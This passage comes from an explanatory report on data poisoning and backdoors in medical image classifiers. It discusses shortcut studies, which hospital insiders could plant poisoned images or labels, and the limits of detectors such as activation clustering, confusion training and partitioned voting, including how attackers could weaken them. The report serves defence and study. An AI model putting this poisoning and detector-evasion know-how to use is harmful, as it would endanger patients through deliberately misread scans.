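The surgical ink study has the cleanest design because it compares the same lesions with and without the mark. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a network that had been trained on more than 120,000 skin images and approved as a medical device in Europe. The test set was 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, each photographed before and after someone marked the skin with a violet surgical marker. With the marks, specificity, the share of harmless moles the network recognised as harmless, fell from 84.1% to 45.8%, and false alarms rose from 17 to 58. When the researchers cropped the marked photographs to the lesion, specificity rose to 97.2%.

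With "melanoma" as the target label, the marked moles had the equivalent of a 54% attack success rate, compared with 16% for the same moles without ink. A full test would also need a control network trained without inked images. The study suggests, as a possible cause, that ink was common in the melanoma training images.

### COVID-19 images from a different source

The accidental case closest to the claimed range of 100 to 500 images comes from the pandemic. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) copied the way many developers had built their training data. They combined 408 COVID-19 X-rays from a public repository of publication figures and web images with 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 from the NIH collection. After they set aside images for validation and testing, about 82,500 remained for training, of which about 330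 were COVID-19 X-rays.

The networks did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. To find out why, the researchers swapped the text markers between a COVID-19-positive X-ray and a COVID-19-negative one. The swap raised the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 about a millionfold for the negative image and lowered them by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect.

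A network therefore learned from a few hundred images to rely on irrelevant marks in a large dataset. Those images were the entire COVID-19 class, with no ordinary COVID-19 images to contradict the cue. They also differed from the NIH images in several ways, including arrows, image borders and the position of the patient's shoulders. DeGrave and colleagues did not vary the number of images, so their experiment cannot show how many the network needed.

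Collecting X-rays of patients with and without COVID-19 from the same region did not solve the problem. Networks trained on 1,596 COVID-19 X-rays and 96,270 others, all from hospitals in and around Valencia, also did much worse on the other dataset. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the researchers advise that every participating hospital supply images of patients both with and without the disease.

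Later work suggests that such cues go well beyond text and tokens. *Mask of Truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2025) trained networks to recognise five conditions using 93,203 chest X-rays from the Spanish PadChest collection. For all five, the networks did better on test images with the lungs blanked out than on images that showed only the lungs. Some useful signs, such as the size of the heart, lie outside the lungs, and a blanked-out area still shows the lungs' outline. Yet even with a whole box around the lungs removed, networks trained on such images had an AUROC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia, compared with 0.60 for a model that used only the patient's age and sex and the direction of the X-ray.

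The same researchers got a more reassuring result with 1,345 photographs of the eye. Without the optic disc, which doctors examine for glaucoma, the networks did little or no better than chance. Shortcuts therefore depend on the dataset. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* warns that ageing sensors and software updates could also create shortcuts on a single device if researchers scan one group of patients after the other.

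### Common cues and rare triggers

Shortcuts show that networks learn medically irrelevant marks from real hospital images during ordinary training. This makes backdoors in medical classifiers more plausible, since most backdoor experiments used marks that researchers had added digitally. But accidental cues usually appear in many training images, so shortcuts are of little use for estimating how many poisoned images an attacker needs.

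In Pedersen and colleagues' NIH test set, 12,186 of 25,596 X-rays are labelled as showing a chest drain, and only 14% of those show a pneumothorax, compared with 7% of the rest. Even allowing for errors in those labels, a drain is a weak clue with thousands of examples. The bright square in the pneumonia example appears in only 250 training images, but it is a perfect clue because all of them are labelled "normal". A network could learn either clue and miss the other.

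Shortcuts and backdoors also behave differently when a classifier moves to another hospital. A shortcut usually lowers accuracy there because the cue no longer goes with the disease, as in Indiana. A backdoor leaves accuracy unchanged wherever the trigger is absent. Testing at a second hospital may therefore reveal a shortcut but not a backdoor, and it doesn't reveal every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that differences in patient positioning carried over from one dataset to the other, so a network could use them and still do well on both.

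Nobody chooses a shortcut or controls when it appears. Someone who knew about one could still exploit it without poisoning any data, as the swapped text markers show. If a classifier already relies on a shortcut, part of its measured ASR might come from that shortcut rather than the poisoning, which is another reason to test an unpoisoned model on the same marked images.

### Who controls the image and who controls the label

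Abtahi lists radiology technicians, pathology staff, medical records staff, data analysts and research coordinators as insiders with legitimate access to data collection. The list is an assumption of the threat analysis and does not come from a survey of hospitals. Accounts of how researchers built the large X-ray collections give a better idea of what each of these people could change.

Technicians already place the metal tokens, so they could also mark both the scans that later enter a training set and the patient scan that the attacker wants misread. But they usually do not control the labels. In the NIH collection, software extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports. At Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues labelled 405 reports by hand and trained software to label the rest. In Indiana, curators read the reports. If a technician added a square to an X-ray with pneumonia, the image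 would therefore still be labelled "pneumonia" unless the technician could also change the report.

A technician is therefore limited to a clean-label attack, which none of the medical experiments with known poison counts tested. An analyst who edits the final table of labels could carry out a dirty-label attack, but far fewer people probably have that access.

False labels from such an analyst would be hard to tell from ordinary mistakes. In a test on 122 reports, the Mount Sinai software missed pneumonia in 7 of the 41 reports that mentioned it and wrongly found it in 7 of the other 81. If those rates held for all 42,396 X-rays, about 2,500 images with pneumonia would be labelled as not having it, ten times the 250 in the example. These mistakes are not tied to a mark, so they would not create a backdoor. Some collections are labelled more carefully. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific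 Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses one in which a radiologist outlined every pneumothorax.

No one reliably looks at every image, either. Pedersen and colleagues found a skull X-ray labelled with lung diseases in PadChest, along with duplicate images and patients recorded as both male and female. The NIH collection contains a plain grey image. If a skull X-ray can stay in a chest X-ray collection for years, an image with a small square in one corner probably can too. However, these are public research collections, and a company preparing a medical device may check its data more carefully.

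For some datasets, an attacker would not need a job in a hospital. The COVID-19 repository took images from publications and websites, so in principle an outsider could have added one by publishing it. Adding 250 would have been harder, because they would have made up more than a third of the enlarged repository.

Access to images also has no effect until someone trains on them. The NIH X-rays date from 1992 to 2015 and those in PadChest from 2009 to 2017, so hospital staff today cannot add to the original releases. Abtahi's radiology scenario assumes that developers retrain the classifier on new images from the hospital's archive. If a hospital buys a finished product and the manufacturer never trains on the hospital's scans, hospital staff cannot poison the product this way. The studies of these collections do not show how often manufacturers retrain on customers' images, so much of the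 access that the scenario assumes is uncertain.

### What a lack of reported attacks would mean

Abtahi's eight scenarios are hypothetical, so they do not add to the record of real attacks. The only real attack Abtahi cites as a basis for any of them is SolarWinds, in which hackers hid malicious code in updates to network management software. That attack shows that a supplier can pass a compromise on to many customers, but it involved neither training data nor medical images.

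A thorough search that found no poisoned classifier in use would still be weak evidence that none exists. If one attack in 20 became public, the chance of hearing about none would be 95% after one attack, 36% after 20 and less than 1% after 100. The lack of reports would then be evidence against frequent attacks, but hardly any evidence against a few. If only one attack in 1,000 became public, the chance of hearing about none would be 90% even after 100 attacks.

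The true rate of attacks is unknown, partly because they would be hard to notice. A backdoor acts only on marked scans, and a single missed pneumonia looks like an ordinary error. Even the drain shortcut, which affected most of the pneumothorax cases in a public test set, took a radiologist's review to uncover. But the lack of reported attacks could equally mean that hardly anyone has tried, and there are reasons to think the rate is low. An attacker has to reach both the training data and a later patient's scan, and someone with that much access may have simpler ways to do harm.

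A reported failure would also be hard to interpret. If a skin classifier began to label inked moles as cancerous, the cause could be an attacker or the habits of the surgeons whose photographs it trained on. The errors would look the same, so investigators would need the training images and a record of who added them to identify the cause.

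## Finding and removing a few hundred poisoned images

A test set without marked images does not reveal a backdoor. Developers who suspect one can search the training set for poisoned images, examine or repair the finished model, or check each new scan before trusting the model's answer. Searching the training set gets much harder as it grows.

### Outliers in the network's internal features

Many detectors start from a network already trained on the suspect data and examine its features, the numbers that its later layers compute for each image. In the pneumonia example, the network classifies both a healthy X-ray and a marked X-ray of pneumonia as "normal", the first because the lungs are clear and the second because of the bright square. Their features should therefore differ, even though their labels are the same.

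Two standard detectors look for this difference within each class. Spectral signature analysis subtracts the class average from each image's features, finds the direction in which the results vary most, and scores each image by its squared distance from the average along that direction. Activation clustering compresses the features to about ten numbers per image, splits the class into two groups of similar images, and flags the smaller group if it is small enough.

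Tamang tested both on the small chest X-rays. Activation clustering found at least 99.5% of the poisoned images on average, whether there were 47, 235 or 471 of them. It raised no false alarms on unpoisoned X-rays in any of five runs.

The AUROC for spectral analysis falls from 0.986 with 47 poisoned images to 0.894 with 471, mostly because of how Tamang scores it. Tamang ranks the images within each class and then pools the classes, so the top-ranked images in the "pneumonia" class, none of which is poisoned, score as high as those in the "normal" class. On this measure, a detector that ranked every poisoned image above every clean one in the "normal" class would get 0.986 and 0.900, almost the same as Tamang's results.

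Both detectors failed on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 poisoned photographs, although the attack success rate (ASR) was 97.2%. Activation clustering flagged nothing because the poisoned photographs made up half of the target class, and Tamang's clustering rule never flags a group larger than 35% of its class. Spectral analysis had an AUROC of 0.545, little better than guessing. Tamang doesn't explain this result, but judging by the scoring method, the reason may be that when half of a class is poisoned, the class average lies midway between the clean and the poisoned images, so both get similar scores. A few hundred poisoned images could have this effect only in a small class, such as the COVID-19 class in Matsuo and Takemoto's experiment.

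In a large class, the clean images can hide the poisoned ones. Suppose that poisoned images are a share ε of the class and that their features lie a distance d from those of the clean images. They add ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance in that direction. If σ is the largest standard deviation of the clean images in any direction, spectral analysis will find the poison only if, roughly,

d > σ / √(ε(1 − ε))

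d has to be about 5 standard deviations when 47 of the 1,261 X-rays then labelled "normal" in Tamang's dataset are marked, and about 45 when 250 of 500,000 are. Activation clustering has a similar limit because it also looks for the division that accounts for the most variance. Tamang's results on 4,708 X-rays are therefore a poor guide to how these methods would perform on a pooled archive of a million.

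*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) instead looks for local outliers by comparing each sample with its nearest neighbours. This avoids averaging over a whole class, but the developer still has to choose the score above which to reject a sample.

False alarms can also vary from run to run. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10 data, Tamang's clustering flagged none of the 50,000 photographs in three runs, but flagged 1,731 and 1,499 in the other two. A developer who trained only one network might have concluded that someone had poisoned 3% of the data.

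Tamang used only a simple patch, and other triggers are harder to find. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, tested 11 attacks on CIFAR-10. Activation clustering found all of the poisoned images in the attack with a simple patch and none in six of the others. A refined form of spectral analysis found at least about 78% of the poisoned images in every attack on CIFAR-10, but none in four of nine attacks on a set of traffic signs.

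### Active detection during training

Qi and colleagues argue that such detectors are unreliable because they depend on whatever traces an attack happens to leave in the network. Their own method, confusion training, makes a network unlearn the ordinary task while it keeps the backdoor. The developer needs a small set of trusted images without the trigger and then takes three steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data in the usual way, which installs any backdoor.
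2. Continue training on two batches at a time. One contains suspect images with the labels on file. The other contains trusted images with deliberately wrong labels, which change at every step and count more heavily in the loss.
3. Flag every suspect image for which the network's answer still matches the label on file.

The wrong labels stop the network from associating healthy lungs with "normal". None of the trusted images carries the square, so the network still associates the square with "normal" and gives the marked X-rays their false label. In practice, the researchers repeat the process several times, each time dropping the images the network fits worst.

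On CIFAR-10, confusion training found at least 96% of the poisoned images in all 11 attacks and wrongly flagged at most 3.5% of the clean ones. Qi and colleagues then deleted the flagged images and trained a new network on the rest. For each attack, they tried to use the lowest poisoning rate that still worked well. The table gives the ASR after this and four other defences.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | No defence | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | Trigger reconstruction | Fine-pruning | Confusion training |
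|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, false labels | 100% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| Blended picture, false labels | 94% | 7% | 31% | 63% | 85% | 2% |
| Patch, correct labels | 100% | 54% | 98% | 1% | 94% | 1% |
| Stripes, correct labels | 80% | 1% | 0% | 83% | 57% | 0% |
| Slight warping | 94% | 4% | 1% | 91% | 2% | 1% |

Confusion training did best overall, and the new networks were at least 92.4% accurate, compared with 93% to 94% without a defence. These results required 2,000 trusted photographs. With only 250, the method wrongly flagged up to 21% of the clean images, though networks trained on the remaining images were more than 91% accurate. The method was also unstable with two of the four network designs tested.

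The method still worked against most attacks when only 50 of the 50,000 images were poisoned. On ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million photographs, it found at least 99.5% of the poison and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the clean images. But Qi and colleagues poisoned 1% of ImageNet, about 13,000 images, so this test does not show whether the method would find 250 poisoned images in a million.

The experiments with confusion training did not include medical images, and a classifier that only separates "pneumonia" from "normal" could cause an additional problem. Each trusted X-ray has only one possible wrong label, so confusion training would teach the network to give the opposite of the correct answer. Its output would then match any label that was already wrong, including ordinary mistakes. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai X-rays probably made thousands of mistakes, which could easily outnumber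 the poisoned images.

### The same detector in a larger dataset

Suppose a detector catches 95% of poisoned images and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. The share of its flags that are correct is

0.95m / (0.95m + 0.01(N − m))

| Dataset size (N), with m = 250 | Poisoned images flagged | Clean images flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 238 | 98 | 71% |
| 100,000 | 238 | 998 | 19% |
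| 1,000,000 | 238 | 9,998 | 2.3% |

If developers delete everything the detector flags, they lose only 1% of their clean data to false alarms. About 12 poisoned images remain, which is probably too few for most attacks on a large dataset, although 20 were enough for one clean-label attack on CIFAR-10. The clean images they lose may not be a random 1%, however, because a detector that looks for outliers may well flag unusual scans. These could include scans of the rare diseases for which the dataset has the fewest examples.

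False alarms matter more to someone who wants to confirm an attack and find its source. At N = 1,000,000, a person would need about 170 hours to check every flagged image at one minute each. Even with the 0.1% false-alarm rate from the ImageNet test, only about 19% of the flagged images would be poisoned.

Counting the flags for each hospital makes the search easier. If one of 50 equal contributors to the million images supplied all 250 poisoned ones, it would have about 435 flags and each of the others about 200, a difference far too large to be chance. An unusual scanner could cause a similar gap, so investigators would still have to look at the images. Abtahi warns that although American and European privacy rules allow some data processing for security, most institutions avoid large-scale searches for anomalies in identifiable records because of the compliance risk. This should be less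 of an obstacle for developers who hold only de-identified X-rays.

The calculation assumes that the detector still catches 95% of the poison as the dataset grows, but the variance formula gives reason to doubt this. Attackers who know how detectors work can also weaken many of them by making the poisoned images look less unusual.

### Examining and repairing a finished model

A hospital that buys a classifier usually cannot inspect the training images, but it can search for a trigger if it has access to the model. For each possible label, trigger reconstruction computes the smallest patch that makes the model assign that label to nearly every image in a clean set. It should take large changes to make the model label every pneumonia X-ray "normal", so if a few pixels in one corner are enough, they are probably a trigger. The size of the original training set does not directly affect this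 search. To remove the trigger's effect, the developer can add the reconstructed patch to correctly labelled images and retrain the model to ignore it.

The best-known version of trigger reconstruction, Neural Cleanse, assumes that triggers are smaller than the natural features of a class. *IBD*, a paper on another detector, notes that this is not true of every trigger. In tests by Qi and colleagues, trigger reconstruction nearly eliminated the patch backdoors but had almost no effect on the stripe and warping backdoors. Neural Cleanse also judges whether a patch is suspiciously small by comparing it with the patches for the other classes, and a classifier with two classes allows only one comparison.

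In a master's thesis at the United Arab Emirates University, *Detecting Data Poisoning Attacks in Medical Imaging*, Asgar (2025) tested another way to examine finished models. The attack swapped labels on chest X-rays and used no trigger. Asgar trained a second classifier to tell poisoned models from clean ones, using features derived from explanation methods, and it reached an AUROC of 0.86. Such a classifier would give a useful warning but would not identify the poisoned images. It might also do worse against a backdoor, which barely changes how a model treats ordinary X-rays, while swapped labels can change this. Asgar also tried "friendly noise", a defence that adds noise to the training images, but it gave limited test accuracy on X-rays despite its success elsewhere.

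Developers can also fine-tune the model on trusted images to try to remove a backdoor they haven't found. But clean images do little to weaken the link between the trigger and the target label, and the backdoors in Matsuo and Takemoto's COVID-19 networks partly survived fine-tuning.

Before fine-tuning, fine-pruning removes neurons in the last convolutional layer that are mostly inactive on clean images, on the assumption that they may serve the backdoor. *Evolutionary Trigger Detection and Lightweight Model Repair Based Backdoor Defense* (2024) notes that this inevitably affects accuracy on clean images because the model needs that layer. In the tests on CIFAR-10, accuracy dropped to between 81% and 85%, and the simple patch still worked every time. Qi and colleagues link the poor results to their low poisoning rates, which suggests that fine-pruning may also work poorly against a few hundred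 poisoned images.

Distillation worked better. It trains the backdoored network to imitate the internal responses of a copy fine-tuned on clean images. This reduced the attack success rate to 13% or less in ten of the 11 attacks on CIFAR-10, but it also lowered accuracy to between 82% and 87%, a loss few hospitals would accept as a precaution.

*InstantForget* (Yu, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and checks each new image. It measures how far the image's features are from those of trusted images. If the distance exceeds a threshold, which happens for about 10% of clean images, it replaces the features with the average for all classes except the attacker's target.

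Yu tested this method on brain MRI scans and COVID-19 X-rays, with 10% of the training data poisoned. The attack success rate fell to 0% for both a patch and a blended trigger. But the method also flagged 8% to 10% of the clean scans, and accuracy within the target class was only 74% to 80%. If one scan in 10,000 carried a trigger, a hospital would get roughly 1,000 false alarms for each real detection.

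The method also requires the defender to know which class the attacker is targeting. In the pneumonia example, it would label nearly every flagged scan "pneumonia", so sending those scans to a radiologist would make more sense. The results may not hold for other networks. For two of the eight network designs tested on CIFAR-10, the same settings detected only 27% and 10% of the marked images.

### Comparing independently trained models

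A model that has never learned the trigger should predict a different class from the label on a dirty-label image. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) uses this to search training data, comparing the suspect model with CLIP, the image–caption model that Carlini and Terzis attacked. It flags an image if CLIP gives its label a low probability but the suspect model gives it a high one. Clean-label poison has correct labels, so the main clue is the suspect model's high confidence. To use this method, hospitals would need a second model that can interpret X-rays and was not trained on the same poison.

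Abtahi proposes a similar comparison, called MEDLEY, for classifiers already in use. In the radiology scenario, a hospital would run the current version of its classifier alongside the two previous versions and other vendors' products. Radiologists would review cases where the current version disagreed with the earlier ones and look for patterns, such as a sudden rise in disagreements about one group of patients.

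The proposal has not been validated. Abtahi describes all the configurations as theoretical and lists the number of alerts, the false-positive rate and the computing requirements as open questions. Abtahi estimates that expert radiologists disagree on 3% to 5% of cases. If the models disagreed as often, 10,000 scans would produce 300 to 500 disagreements, and a single marked scan would be easy to overlook among them. Earlier versions of a product would also give no warning if they had been trained on the same poisoned images.

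### Partitioned training and a certified vote

Unlike the defences described so far, partitioned training guarantees that an attack will fail, up to a certain number of poisoned images. Developers divide the dataset into separate parts, train one model on each part, and combine the models' predictions for each scan by vote. A fixed rule assigns each image to a single part, so one poisoned image can affect only one model.

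Suppose that developers divide a million X-rays among 1,000 models, with 1,000 images each, and that the models vote 800 to 200 for "pneumonia" on a particular scan. Each model that an attacker turns around takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. With 299 poisoned images, the attacker could change the vote to 501 to 499 at most, so the result would stay the same. In general, if the winning answer has a votes and the other has b, the number of poisoned images needed to change the result is at least

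(a − b) / 2

The guarantee also covers scans that carry the trigger, because it limits how many models the attacker can influence. It ensures only that poisoning has not changed the result, so the models could still be wrong for other reasons.

With 10,000 X-rays, developers could train only ten models of this kind. A vote of 8 to 2 would withstand two poisoned images, and a unanimous vote would withstand only four. This method can therefore withstand more poisoned images when the dataset is larger, which is consistent with the lethal dose conjecture.

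Splitting the data this way lowers accuracy, because each model learns from 1,000 images instead of a million. Voting corrects some errors made by individual models, but not those the models share. If a disease appears in one X-ray out of 500, each part contains about two examples, and most of the models will probably miss it. Developers could train 100 models on 10,000 images each, giving each model about 20 examples, but a vote of 80 to 20 would withstand only 29 poisoned images.

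Difficult scans have weaker guarantees because the models' votes are closer. With 1,000 models, a vote of 550 to 450 withstands up to 49 poisoned images, so 250 could overturn it. A hospital would also have to run all 1,000 models on every scan, although each could be much smaller than a model used alone.

### What regulators ask for

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts to manipulate them. Where appropriate, their developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data, which the Act calls data poisoning. Medical software generally counts as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale. The article does not prescribe a test or state how many poisoned images a system should withstand. Abtahi criticises the Act and the EU's medical device rules for lacking specific requirements for adversarial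 testing.

Manufacturers also have more time to comply than the Act originally gave them. As The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issues guidance on AI in medical devices that covers a product's whole life. According to Abtahi, it calls for plans describing future model changes in advance and for continuous performance monitoring, but it focuses more on gradual decline than on attacks. Such monitoring would probably miss a backdoor. A draft that the FDA published in January 2025 does list data poisoning among the threats manufacturers should consider, but FDA guidance is not binding.

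Tamang cites a November 2025 warning from a cybersecurity group of more than 400 health care organisations, which named model poisoning as a threat that requires dedicated defences. A June 2026 presidential order directs federal agencies to help operators of critical infrastructure, including rural hospitals, obtain cybersecurity tools, but does not mention data poisoning.
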